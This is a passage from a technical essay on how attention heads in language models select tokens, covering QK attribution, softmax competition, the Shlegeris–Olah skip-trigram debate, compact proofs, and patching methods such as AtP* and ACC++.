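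The bias terms can be informative. In the "Aunt Mary Sue" example, the destination bias interacts with general name features at the source, which suggests that the heads tend to attend to names whatever the current token is. But without rotary embeddings or layer normalisation, a term that pairs a destination feature with the source bias acts like a key bias, so it could be the largest in the list and still have no effect on the attention pattern.

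With 100 active features at each position, the list for a single score has 10,000 feature pairs and another 404 terms that involve a bias or an error. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* starts from the intuition that most pairs only add noise to the scores and have practically no effect on the pattern after the softmax, so it uses a mask to select the pairs that matter. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead looks for a small number of interpretable directions in the space that queries and keys share. Scores are high when the features of a query and a key line up in those directions.

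### Which heads carry an edge

A list of feature pairs is useful only for a head that matters to the behaviour under study, and an attribution graph doesn't identify those heads because one edge can combine many routes through many layers. With 12 heads per layer and ten layers between two features, a route can pass through any one head or none at each layer, which gives about 138 billion possible routes.

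Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one. An edge then has three parts, which pass through the attention heads, the MLP and the residual stream. The attention part is

Σ_h a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_OV^h v_s) × A^h(p_s, p_t)

Here v_s and v_t are the directions of the source and target features, a_s and a_t are their activations, and A^h(p_s, p_t) is head h's attention probability from the target's position to the source's. Each head's term in the sum is its head loading.

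The researcher finds the heads with the highest loadings on an edge, since the loadings show what each head did with its attention. The researcher then uses QK attribution to examine the feature pairs behind those heads' scores and see why they attended there.

Attributions through MLPs are linear with transcoders but not with sparse autoencoders, so those computed with sparse autoencoders may be specific to one prompt or hard to interpret. Kamath and colleagues accepted this drawback because the alternatives they tried accumulated larger errors from layer to layer.

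### Tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues revisited the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". A small set of heads carries the edges from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction. Their attention scores combine two heuristics, one that favors any name and a more specific one that favors the name of an aunt or uncle.

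Another set of heads had already recorded at "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt". These heads attended from "Sally" back to "Aunt" because first-name features at the destination matched features at the source for a title before a name. This step is the first half of induction, which the frozen graph had left unexplained. Kamath and colleagues did not examine how position affects these attention scores, though it would probably matter in a text with several titled names.

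To test the account, they chose heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of all the heads in the model, and reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in the input to the QK circuit. The OV circuit still received the original features, so "Sally" carried the same content. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This is stronger evidence than an attribution alone, because the steered heads recomputed their attention patterns and the model's behaviour changed as expected.

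When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't steering, they could get the same effect by steering fewer than half as many heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", later heads compensate by attending to it instead. If so, freezing the other heads hides this part of the model's response and makes the steered heads look more important than they are in the intact model. Kamath and colleagues left a closer study of this to future work.

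A multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, gave a similar result. The original attribution graph connected the "B" in the list to the "B" in the answer, but didn't show how the model identified B as correct. In the heads that carried this edge, the attention scores depended on a "correct answer" feature at the source. One part of the score paired this feature with the bias at the destination, so these heads always tend to attend to correct answers. Luger and colleagues revisited one of the heads and describe another pairing, between the "correct answer" feature and a destination feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. The OV circuit then copies the option's label.

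Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B, either alone or while adding them to A or C. They changed the features only on the key side and tracked how the model's answer shifted. They regard the results as validating the mechanism, though they couldn't fully explain how the model identifies the correct answer. Features for 1945 and the end of World War II contribute, but error terms obscure the inputs from other tokens.

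In a third case, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when the prompt has "red" instead. Kamath and colleagues found that some heads, which they call concordance heads, attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, while others, the discordance heads, do so when they don't. Pairing yellow with banana raises the attention score in concordance heads and lowers it in discordance heads, and pairing red with banana does the reverse. The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the one stated, but they found no clear evidence of that.

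They then steered the input to the queries of these heads, adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". The eigenvalues of W_QK, which can be computed without a prompt, are mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads, as one would expect if the first group attends to matches and the second to mismatches.

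### Where the scores stop short of the pattern

These interventions support the pairs that QK attribution identifies, but Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not directly explain the attention pattern itself", because the pattern comes from competition between the scores at several positions. Explaining why a head attended to one token may require explaining why it didn't attend to others. Their method gives the terms of every score, including negative terms, so the information is available. But they have no automatic way to find the important inhibitory effects, so someone has to look through the other positions by hand. They call finding these effects an important direction for future work.

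Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 where such an effect is central. They wrote 185 sentences of the form "[five cities] are all cities in [country]", each with one foreign city. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

To find out why, they computed the head's query vectors for countries and its key vectors for cities, and subtracted each group's average. A country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities, with an average cosine similarity of −0.47. For cities elsewhere the average was close to zero, at +0.01. The head therefore lowers the scores of the country's own cities and does little to raise the score of a foreign city. The softmax then gives the foreign city the attention that the others lose. An attribution for the foreign city alone would probably miss this,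 since the cause lies in the other cities' scores.

Even when the relevant pair of features is clear, it may not give a general rule. Luger and colleagues studied another head, which joins years that the tokeniser has split in two. In "1776", for example, it attends from "776" back to "1". The QK attributions pair a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits that follow, which suggests that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tried each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Neither the attributions nor the attention patterns on individual examples had revealed this limit.

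Explaining the pattern directly has proved difficult. Before QK attributions, Jermyn and colleagues trained features for queries and keys so that their combined scores, after a softmax, would reproduce a head's attention pattern. With the simplest kind of feature, they struggled to match the pattern closely while keeping the number of active features low. About a thousand features related to induction accounted for nearly all of the match they achieved, and adding more features didn't help. They suspected such simple features may be unable to represent how attention patterns form.

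Another option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes a model's attention patterns sparse, so that most pairs of positions have no effect. On ten attribution graphs, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution, which leaves much less to inspect in the second step. However, the result applies to the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

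### A model whose weights reveal the winner

The outcome of the competition can be predicted from the weights alone in at least one small model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers with one attention head and no MLP to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and these averaged 99.92% accuracy.

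In all of these models, the QK table was almost exactly the product of two vectors, one for the destination token and one for the source token. This component was about 620 times as strong as the next largest. The destination vector was almost constant, so the attention score hardly depended on the number at the destination. The source vector rose steadily with the size of the number, adding about 1.24 to the score at each step. Since e^1.24 is about 3.4, each number received about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. The OV table copied whatever the head attended to, except for some of the smallest numbers, which are rarely the maximum of four. Position made almost no difference.

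The QK table therefore ranks all 64 numbers in advance, in the same order for every destination. Whichever numbers appear, the largest has the highest score, and the OV circuit raises that number's logit.

How much attention the largest number gets still depends on the other numbers. If the other three are all ten steps lower, it gets practically all of the attention. If they are all one step lower, it gets about 53%. Adding a fourth number one step lower, with the same weights, would reduce this to 46%, and the copies of the wrong number would together get more attention than the right one.

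Gross and colleagues dealt with this by proving a lower bound on accuracy that covers every possible set of competitors. Checking all 16.8 million sequences is possible but slow, so they showed that, for a given maximum and final token, it is enough to check sequences whose remaining positions all hold the same number.

The argument is simplest if position is ignored. Take the logit of some wrong answer minus the logit of the right one, which has to be negative. Multiplying it by the softmax denominator Z doesn't change its sign, because Z is positive, and leaves

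Σ_j exp(s_j)(g_j + g_direct)

where g_j is the effect of source j on the difference between the two logits and g_direct is the effect of the direct path. This is a sum with a separate term for each position. For a mixed sequence, it equals the average of the sums for sequences that repeat just one of the remaining numbers. If all of those are negative, so is the mixed one. The proof thus deals with the competition exactly, without freezing any attention pattern.

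This proof took about four million times less computation than checking every sequence, and it guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. For example, replacing the QK table with a simple approximation reduced the bound to 67.5% in one version, because a proof must cover the case where all the small errors combine in the worst possible way.

Several features of the task and model made this possible. Every destination needed the same ranking of sources, and that ranking also gave the correct answer. The model had a single attention head, with no MLP or layer normalisation to alter the head's inputs or outputs. Gross and colleagues confirmed the approach on 604 more models with other sequence lengths, but left larger models and more complex tasks to future work.

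A ranking can also divide work between heads. In the small model in *an ov coherent toy model of attention head superposition*, each text contains two relevant tokens from the set 1 to 4, and the correct output depends on the pair. One head attends to 2 if it is present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The other head uses the reverse order, so when the two tokens differ, each head attends to a different one and the model receives information about both.

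Nobody has established how common such rankings are in language models. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could attend to A when A is present and to B otherwise by giving A a higher score, and they list how often this happens as an open question. They have so far examined one destination and one source at a time, so any logic that depends on competition between sources "would be invisible to us".

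## The case that a weight cannot be read apart from its competitors and the data

In a skip-trigram description, each earlier token makes its own contribution to the prediction. Once they had these tables, Elhage and colleagues said the one-layer model was in a form where "all parameters are contextualized and understandable", and compared this to knowing the weights of a giant linear regression. In a linear regression, raising one input by 1 changes the prediction by the same amount whatever the other inputs are.

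In 2023 Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that attention heads don't work like this. A head that attends more to one token attends less to the others, so it can respond to combinations of earlier tokens. He argued that you may then be unable to tell what one entry in its tables does without knowing the other entries and the kind of text the model processes.

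### The four-string task

Shlegeris's example is a task with only four possible texts: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model sees the first three letters and predicts the fourth. If the first letter is A, the answer is T when the second letter is C and F when it is D. If the first letter is B, the answers are reversed. This is the exclusive-or function, because the answer is T when exactly one of the statements "the first letter is A" and "the second letter is D" is true.

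A model with one layer, two heads and no MLP can solve the task. The model makes its prediction at Q, so only the attention from Q matters. Head 1 gives B a very high score, C and D a score of 0, and A and Q very low scores. Its OV circuit raises T when the head attends to C, raises F when the head attends to D, and writes nothing for the other letters. Head 2 instead gives A the very high score and B and Q the very low scores, and its OV circuit raises F for C and T for D.

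| Text | Head 1 attends to | Head 1 raises | Head 2 attends to | Head 2 raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACQ | C | T | A | nothing |
| ADQ | D | F | A | nothing |
| BCQ | B | nothing | C | F |
| BDQ | B | nothing | D | T |

On ACQ, scores of 10 for "very high" and −10 for "very low" are enough for head 1 to give C more than 99.99% of its attention.

No sum of skip-trigrams can do the same. A skip-trigram that ends at Q adds a fixed amount to the logits whenever its source letter is present. Let g_A be the amount that A adds to the logit of T minus the logit of F, and define g_B, g_C and g_D in the same way. Let g_Q cover everything that comes from Q itself, including the direct path. To get all four texts right, the model needs

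g_Q + g_A + g_C > 0

g_Q + g_B + g_D > 0

g_Q + g_A + g_D < 0

g_Q + g_B + g_C < 0

Adding the first two lines gives 2g_Q + g_A + g_B + g_C + g_D > 0. Adding the last two gives the same sum, but less than 0. So no choice of numbers satisfies all four lines, though some satisfy three. Letting the skip-trigrams depend on position doesn't help, because each letter always appears in the same place.

A single head can't solve the task either. Multiplying the logit difference by the head's softmax denominator, as in Gross and colleagues' proof, gives a sum with one term per position and the same sign as the logit difference, so the same contradiction follows. The contradiction doesn't arise with two heads because their denominators differ, and multiplying by both produces terms that mix positions.

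Shlegeris notes that a single head is enough to go beyond a sum of skip-trigrams, and that he used two because exclusive-or is an especially clean example. On its own, head 1 favours T on ACQ and F on ADQ, and has no preference on BCQ or BDQ. Swapping C for D therefore changes the logits after A but not after B, whereas in a sum of skip-trigrams the swap would make the same change in both cases.

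Four skip-quadgrams, longer patterns such as "A ... C ... Q T" that include two earlier letters, would solve the task. But Shlegeris argues that for any pattern length, a one-layer model with enough heads and a large enough vocabulary can compute something that patterns of that length can't, because the softmax makes every score interact with every other.

### Capacity and interpretation

The four strings prove that one-layer models can compute functions that no sum of skip-trigrams can. Shlegeris also argues that even if a particular model only implements skip-trigrams, nobody can read them off the weights without referring to the data. The proof about capacity doesn't establish this claim about interpretation, because a trained model might never use its extra capacity.

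A small example shows why the claim about interpretation is plausible. Suppose a head at Q gives A a score of 5 and C a score of 9, and all other scores are negligible. Attending to A raises T, and attending to C raises F. If the training texts contain A or C but never both, the head implements two skip-trigrams, each at full strength. If every text contains both, the same weights give A only about 1.8% of the attention, and "A ... Q T" has almost no effect on what the model does.

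The tables of the four-string model are misleading in a similar way. C has a score of 0 in both heads, and it raises T in one and F in the other, so its two skip-trigrams appear to cancel. B has no effect on any logit in head 1, so a search for large OV entries would miss it. But B's score determines whether head 1 writes anything. Lowering that score from 10 to −10 makes both heads attend to C on BCQ, so their outputs cancel and the model gives T and F equal odds.

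### Heads that switch themselves off

Shlegeris also describes how this might happen in a real language model. A head might attend to nouns in news articles and raise the probability of related nouns. Its skip-trigrams would not help in a Python file, even one containing the same nouns. The head could avoid using them there by attending strongly to Python keywords and writing nothing when it does.

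Suppose a noun has a score of 3 and twenty other tokens have a score of 0. The noun gets about half of the attention. If the text also contains one keyword with a score of 10, the noun's share falls below 0.1%, although its own QK and OV entries haven't changed. Someone reading the tables would find a list of noun associations and, separately, some keywords that attract attention and contribute nothing. They would need to know a fact about text, that keywords mostly occur in code, to see that the keywords turn the associations off in code. Shlegeris doesn't claim that any model works this way, but he isn't willing to rule it out without evidence.

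One attention head in Llama 2-7B partly matches Shlegeris's example. It is active on computer code and attends to the first token on Wikipedia text. When Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, set this head's value vectors to zero, the model's loss rose markedly on code from GitHub and hardly changed on Wikipedia. Whether the head's OV weights matter therefore depends on the kind of text, as Shlegeris's argument requires. However, keywords turn the head off in his example, while the Llama head is off by default and code turns it on. Guo and colleagues chose this head because the condition was easy to interpret, and they found many others whose activity depends on context.

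Training seems to produce such switches readily. Fesser and colleagues trained a single head on a task that required it to suppress its output under some conditions but not others. In every run, the head learned to attend to a sink with a near-zero value rather than spread its attention over vectors that cancel out, which would also have worked in principle.

Some switches can be seen by reading only the weights. Guo and colleagues also trained a one-layer model with one head and an MLP on sequences of characters. After any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character repeats the one before the trigger, and elsewhere it follows ordinary letter-pair frequencies. The head learned to attend to the preceding character at a trigger and to the first token everywhere else. The current character alone turns the head on, so the switch is visible in the QK circuit without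 knowing which texts are common.

Guo and colleagues tried 128 random tokens as the destination in one layer of OLMo-7B, an openly released language model, and found that the sink's attention score was nearly the same for all of them. A roughly constant sink score gives a threshold that other tokens have to exceed, and one can find that threshold without a sample of text. But one can't tell from it what happens when several tokens exceed it together.

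### Olah's defence of the tables

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the framework paper that Shlegeris criticised, called the example clarifying. He said he had known that skip-trigrams compete for attention but hadn't realised the competition could produce this behaviour. He added that the paper calls skip-trigram models "independent" in the sense that the outputs of different heads add up, and that he hadn't intended to claim that skip-trigrams within one head are independent.

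He compares the entries in a QK table to the binding affinities of proteins. A protein with a high affinity for a site can block another protein from binding there. The table of affinities is still correct, but anyone who uses it has to keep in mind what he calls "second order interactions".

This is a good answer to the charge that the tables are wrong. Together with the softmax, the QK and OV tables determine exactly what a one-layer model without an MLP does on any text, including the four strings. It is a weaker defence of the comparison with linear regression, because "second order" suggests a correction to a larger effect, and the four-string model has learned only the interaction. The difference between the logits of T and F averages to zero over the two texts that contain A, and the same is true for B, C and D.

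The analogy with proteins also supports part of Shlegeris's case. To predict how much of a protein will bind, a biochemist needs to know the affinities and also which other proteins are present and in what amounts. Olah accepts something close to this. He suggests that someone with a list of affinities who also knew which chemicals occur together could summarize which ones block which in practice. Both therefore think that summarizing what a head usually does requires the data, but they disagree about whether the table alone counts as an understanding of the weights.

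### Why Olah distrusts accounts tied to one distribution

Olah also replies that he wants interpretability to show whether models will be safe "off-distribution", meaning on inputs unlike those that researchers have examined. An account of which tokens block which in ordinary text is shorter than the full tables and picks out what matters in practice, but it may fail in unusual situations. For example, the description "suggests related nouns in news articles" for Shlegeris's imagined head would be wrong for a news article that quotes a line of Python, while the full tables would give the right answer.

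Olah worries most about narrow distributions. Early in his time at Anthropic, he studied how language models do arithmetic using only arithmetic expressions. He quickly found patterns and partial explanations, but the explanations failed when he returned to the full range of training text, because the components he had identified were also doing other things, often as their main function. Olah calls the investigation casual, so this is an anecdote, but it shows how an explanation can fit every example in a sample and still misdescribe the component. He reluctantly accepts letting some parts of an explanation rest on the whole training distribution, provided there is a strong theoretical argument that they will generalise.

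The safety argument gives a reason to want an account that doesn't depend on the data, but it doesn't show that a usable one exists. The tables are valid for every text because they don't include the outcome of the competition. The reader has to work that out for each text, which amounts to running the head. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^47 possible texts of ten tokens. An account short enough for a person to read must either leave out most of these texts or find a regularity that covers them all.

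The fixed ranking in Gross and colleagues' largest-of-four models is such a regularity, so weights can sometimes be understood without a data distribution. Where no such ranking exists, something has to determine which combinations are worth describing, and the data are the obvious candidate. Shlegeris recommends accepting this dependence on the data. Olah's example shows what can go wrong when the data are too narrow, which is compatible with that advice.

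### How trained models compare

The exchange does not settle how far real models depart from skip-trigrams, a question that some participants in REMIX, a research programme run by Redwood Research, tried to answer. Shlegeris says informally that the model they studied is "somewhat but not excellently described" as a combination of skip-trigrams and bigrams (predictions from the current token alone). He gives no figures, and says he has seen no persuasive evidence either way on whether the approximation is useful for interpretability.

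A later experiment at Anthropic, reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread, looked for skip-trigrams directly. The researchers trained a replacement for a model's attention layer, with a penalty that encourages independent skip-trigrams to split into separate, very simple heads. Some of the resulting heads implemented specific skip-trigrams and others seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. This fits the REMIX summary, since skip-trigrams appear to be only part of what heads do.

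#### Indirect objects

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, by Rabin Adhikari, offers a more controlled test. The task is to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name that has appeared only once, in this case "Mary". Adhikari reduced the task to sequences of symbols: a start token, two different names, a repeat of one of them, a marker, and the answer. With six names there are 60 such sequences.

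A one-layer model with one head and no MLP learned only that the answer was one of the two names, and gave each a probability of about 50%. With two heads, it reached 100% accuracy. Every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so the result shows that such a model can represent a solution but doesn't test whether it generalises to new names.

Skip-grams can perform Adhikari's task, but only if they use position. Adhikari presents it as a task they can't perform, in the spirit of Shlegeris's argument. For example, each name can add 1 to its own logit when it is first or second, and subtract 1 when it is third. The name that appears once then ends with 1, while the repeated name and all the absent names have 0. This rule is a sum with no competition, and Shlegeris's definition of a skip-trigram allows it, so the task is not another case like the four strings.

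The trained model seems to do something similar. One head attends about equally to the first two names and copies them. On average, the other puts half of its attention on the third name and about a quarter on each of the first two. Its output mostly favours the correct name over the repeated one. Adhikari also reports that this head's attention shifts between the two types of sequence, towards whichever of the first two names isn't repeated. That can't hold for two sequences that begin with the same two names. In a one-layer model, the scores of those names don't depend on the third, so the ratio of attention between them must be the same in both sequences.

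Removing positional information would make the task a better test, because the rule above would no longer work. A two-head model that Adhikari trained without positional information reached only about 70% accuracy. It is unclear how much competition contributed to this result.

#### Attention-head superposition

Better evidence comes from a mistake that Olah and his colleagues made and then corrected. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a set of preliminary notes, describes one-layer models trained on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams, all beginning with the same token, occurred unusually often. For example, if 0 had appeared earlier, 1 was followed by 4 and 2 by 5.

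A single head that attends to 0 can't produce both answers, because it writes the same vector whether the current token is 1 or 2. The researchers found each skip-trigram spread over at least two heads. They interpreted this as superposition, in which a model stores more things than it has components by letting them overlap.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) described the algorithm learned by a simpler two-head model. One head always attends to the current token and predicts as if 0 had appeared, so at 1 it raises the logit of 4. The other head attends to 0 if it is present and writes nothing. If 0 is absent, it attends to the current token and lowers the logit of 4 by the same amount, which cancels the prediction. Two heads can handle many of these skip-trigrams without error. Trained models don't separate the roles this neatly, because each head takes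 on a share of the skip-trigrams. Still, the team was no longer sure that superposition was the right description.

Like Shlegeris's, the learned algorithm attends to one token in order to write nothing. Strikingly, the data did consist of skip-trigrams, yet the weights in the simplified version contain no skip-trigram from 0 to 4. Token 0 affects the logits only indirectly, by drawing attention away from the current token. The researchers had generated the data from skip-trigrams and were looking for them in the model, but at first they misunderstood how it worked.

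Competition can also shape the OV weights. In the toy model that labels pairs of tokens from 1 to 4, one head ranks the tokens 1, 4, 3, 2 and the other ranks them in the opposite order. If the text contains 3 and 4, the first head attends to 4 and the second attends to 3. The first head then raises the labels for (2,4), (3,4) and (4,4), but not (1,4), because it would have attended to 1 if 1 had been there. The second head raises (1,3), (3,3) and (3,4), but not (2,3), for the same reason. Only (3,4) gets support from both heads.

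The OV entry from 4 to the label (1,4) makes sense only alongside the QK entry that ranks 1 above 4. On its own it looks like an error, since 4 belongs to that pair. The task doesn't require this arrangement. A single head with at least four dimensions could solve it with a sum of skip-trigrams, attending evenly to both tokens and adding up the evidence for each label. Models with two heads of that size still learned the competitive solution.

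## The case for following each removal through the softmax

On a single text, the competing positions are known and the model has already computed their scores. An experimenter can remove one contribution to a score, recompute the softmax, and measure how much the attention changes. On this view, a contribution matters if removing it changes the attention probability, regardless of its size in the score. The effect is specific to one contribution on one text, so measuring it doesn't require freezing the attention pattern or sampling other texts. In practice, however, a model has far too many contributions to remove one at a time.

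### Estimating a removal from a gradient

Activation patching is a common form of ablation that uses two prompts. One might name Barcelona and ask for its country, while the other does the same with Beijing. The experimenter runs the model on the Barcelona prompt, replaces one component's output with its value from the Beijing prompt, and recomputes everything downstream. The change in the probability of "Spain" measures that component's effect.

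Each component at each position needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion such runs for the neurons of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on one prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all the effects together from a gradient:

estimated effect = (replacement value − original value) · (gradient of the result)

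The gradient shows how much the result, such as the log probability of "Spain", changes when the component changes very slightly. The method needs one run on each prompt and one backward pass, the computation that training uses to find gradients. Researchers can then run activation patching on only the components with the largest estimates.

Exact tests on this shortlist identify false positives by showing that they have little effect, but they miss components that the estimate wrongly ranks low. Kramár and colleagues found many of these among queries and keys, which feed directly into the softmax. When a head is saturated, the gradient through its softmax is close to zero, so the estimate is too, even if the replacement would move most of the head's attention elsewhere.

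### Recomputing the softmax for queries and keys

The correction recomputes the attention probabilities exactly after the replacement, then uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. For a query, this means combining the query from the second prompt with all the keys from the first and applying the softmax again. Each query affects one destination, so this takes about as much compute as calculating the attention pattern once.

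Keys are harder because every later destination uses them. Recomputing a full row of attention probabilities for every key and every destination takes a number of steps that grows with the cube of the prompt's length. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the odds of source k by e^Δ, where Δ is the change in its score, which gives its new probability A_k′ directly. Their estimate for one destination is then equivalent to

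estimated effect = (A_k′ − A_k) × (g_k − g_rest)

Here g_k is the gradient of the result with respect to the attention probability of source k, and g_rest is the attention-weighted average of the same gradient over the other sources. Summing the estimates over destinations gives the key's effect. The number of steps now grows with the square of the sequence length, and correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two extra runs of the model.

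If the result is a logit and the head writes to it directly, g_k is the effect of v_k on that logit and the estimate is exact. It reproduces the three earlier results of removing 2 from the score of "Sally", which were a fall of 2.2, no change and a rise of 0.86. The estimate is only approximate when the head's output also passes through later layers. The correction treats every later softmax as linear, so a saturated head in a later layer can still hide an effect.

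Kramár and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. On the Barcelona prompt in the largest model, many of the queries and keys that plain attribution patching missed greatly changed an attention probability when replaced, as saturation would predict. The query-key correction produced most of the improvement on attention components.

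Their full method, AtP*, also addresses cases where a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers. A small error in either effect can make the estimated total far too small. AtP* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. This helped on single prompt pairs but mattered less when they averaged over many pairs, so they recommend the query-key correction alone for attention components on a set of prompts.

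In these tests, Kramár and colleagues measured how well each method ranks components, since the exact effects of the top-ranked ones can be checked afterwards. They didn't assess whether the estimated effect sizes were accurate. They used only a few sets of prompts, and they caution that models other than Pythia may behave differently.

Newer methods have outperformed plain attribution patching in at least some tests. Jantsch and colleagues ranked the heads and neurons of Llama-3.1-8B by several methods. A ranking scored higher if removing its top components quickly lowered the probability of the right answer and if keeping only those components preserved it. On factual sentences, their method, Layer-wise Target Propagation, scored 123.5 and attribution patching scored 81.4. On the indirect-object task, which asks for the name that appeared only once, their method led narrowly, 86.9 to 84.4.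 Ranking attention heads by the size of their activations scored 92.9 on that task, so a method can do well on this test without following anything through a softmax. The comparison used attribution patching without the query-key correction, so it provides little evidence about how AtP* would have done.

The newer method doesn't solve saturation either, because it passes backwards through the softmax using the local derivative. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that such approximations may fail when components interact strongly. But they found that their component rankings were best when about 80% of the weight went to the paths that control what passes through and 20% to the paths that carry content. The controlling paths include MLP gates as well as queries and keys, so the result supports tracing control in general but doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the softmax.

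### Splitting a score by component and direction

Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing a whole query or key. Explaining why a head attended where it did also requires knowing which earlier components put the relevant information into the query or key. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces this with ACC++, which builds on attention-causal communication (ACC), an earlier method by two of the same researchers. Both methods look for a small set of contributions whose removal would stop a head attending from a given destination to a given source.

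ACC++ begins with a singular value decomposition of the QK matrix, which rewrites the matrix as a sum of matched pairs of directions. Each pair has a direction u_r for the destination, a direction v_r for the source, and a strength σ_r. The attention score of source j from destination i becomes

s_j = Σ_r σ_r (u_r · x_i)(v_r · x_j) / √d

A pair raises the score when the destination vector points along u_r and the source vector points along v_r. A head has at most as many pairs as its query and key vectors have dimensions, which is 64 in GPT-2 small. The directions come from the weights, so nobody has to train a set of features. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) had already used singular vectors to trace how heads communicate in GPT-2 small during the indirect-object task.

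The destination vector x_i can be split by component as well. If o_m is what component m wrote at the destination, its contribution to the score of source j through direction r is

c_mr(j) = σ_r (u_r · o_m)(v_r · x_j) / √d

Franco and colleagues call each combination of a component and a direction a candidate signal. For a head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small, the earlier components are the embedding, 108 heads and nine MLPs, so there are about 7,500 candidates for one destination.

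Each candidate contributes to the score of every source position, including the competing ones, so c_mr is a list with one number per source. Adding the lists for all candidates gives the head's exact scores for that destination. Removing a candidate means subtracting its whole list from those scores and applying the softmax again.

Franco and colleagues also run the search from the source side. Each candidate is what one component writes along v_r, and they remove it from all source positions at once while leaving the query unchanged. Suppose an MLP marks both names in a sentence as proper nouns, which adds 3 to each name's score. Removing the mark from both names lets other words gain attention but does not change the ratio of attention between the two names. Removing it from only one name would make the mark look like the reason the head prefers that name to the other.

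Biases and rotary position embeddings complicate the decomposition, because a score then depends on more than one fixed matrix and two residual vectors. Franco and colleagues account for both by adjusting the destination and source vectors, so that a single decomposition per head is enough at every position. This requires that the query and key matrices don't lose information along any of the head's dimensions, which they checked numerically in the models they used.

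### Comparing a contribution with the average

ACC++ next ranks the candidates by their effect on the attention probability of the chosen source, k. A gradient at the original scores would have the saturation problem again, so Franco and colleagues use integrated gradients, a general attribution method from 2017. They multiply all of the head's scores by a factor t and let t grow from 0 to 1. At t = 0 every score is zero, so attention is spread evenly. At t = 1 the scores have their actual values. Writing A_j(t) for the attention probabilities along the way, a candidate's attribution is

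IG_mr = ∫₀¹ A_k(t) [c_mr(k) − Σ_j A_j(t) c_mr(j)] dt

The brackets contain the candidate's contribution at the chosen source minus its average contribution over all sources, with the average weighted by the current attention probabilities. A candidate that adds the same amount at every source gets an attribution of exactly zero, as it should. Franco and colleagues approximate the integral with 64 steps.

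The formula also gives a positive attribution to candidates that lower the scores of competing sources. With two sources, a candidate that adds 3 to the chosen source's score gets the same attribution as one that subtracts 3 from the other source's score. A list of the largest terms in the chosen source's own score would include only the first. In the head that Luger and colleagues found attending to foreign cities, a candidate that lowers the scores of the country's own cities would get a positive attribution, even if it adds nothing to the foreign city's score.

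Integrated gradients handle saturation by including the steep part of the softmax curve. Suppose two sources have scores of 6 and 0, and a single candidate supplies the 6. The first source has an attention probability of 0.998. Removing the candidate would lower that probability by 0.015 according to the estimate from the derivative, but it actually lowers it by 0.498, to 0.5. The integrated gradient is also 0.498.

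The two numbers agree here because there is only one candidate. If two candidates each supply 3, each has an attribution of 0.249. Removing both lowers the attention probability by 0.498, but removing either one alone lowers it by only 0.045, so testing removals one at a time would suggest that neither matters much. Integrated gradients divide the joint effect between the candidates, so each attribution is a share of the head's departure from even attention and can't be interpreted as the result of one removal.

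EAP-IG combines attribution patching with integrated gradients. It scores connections between components using gradients from several points between two inputs. Franco and colleagues cite a finding that the resulting circuits can vary greatly in structure across models and tasks.

### Greedy removal

ACC++ uses the attributions to rank the candidates, then chooses the final set by removing candidates within the head. It removes the one with the highest attribution, recomputes the attention probability, and repeats until the probability falls below a threshold. It treats the removed candidates as the explanation of why the head attended to that source, then repeats the search in the earlier heads that supplied them. The search begins at the components that directly affect the answer's logit and produces a circuit for one prompt. It needs only one run of the model and no second prompt.

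Franco and colleagues use a greedy search because trying every possible set of candidates would be far too slow. They compute the attributions only once, before removing anything, but the effect of each candidate depends on which others have already been removed. The search can therefore remove more candidates than necessary.

In an example head with three sources, "Sally", "Mary" and "John", one candidate lowers the score of "Mary" by 3, another lowers the score of "John" by 3, and a third raises the score of "Sally" by 1. If these are the only contributions, "Sally" has an attention probability of 0.965. The attributions are 0.237 for each of the first two candidates and 0.158 for the third.

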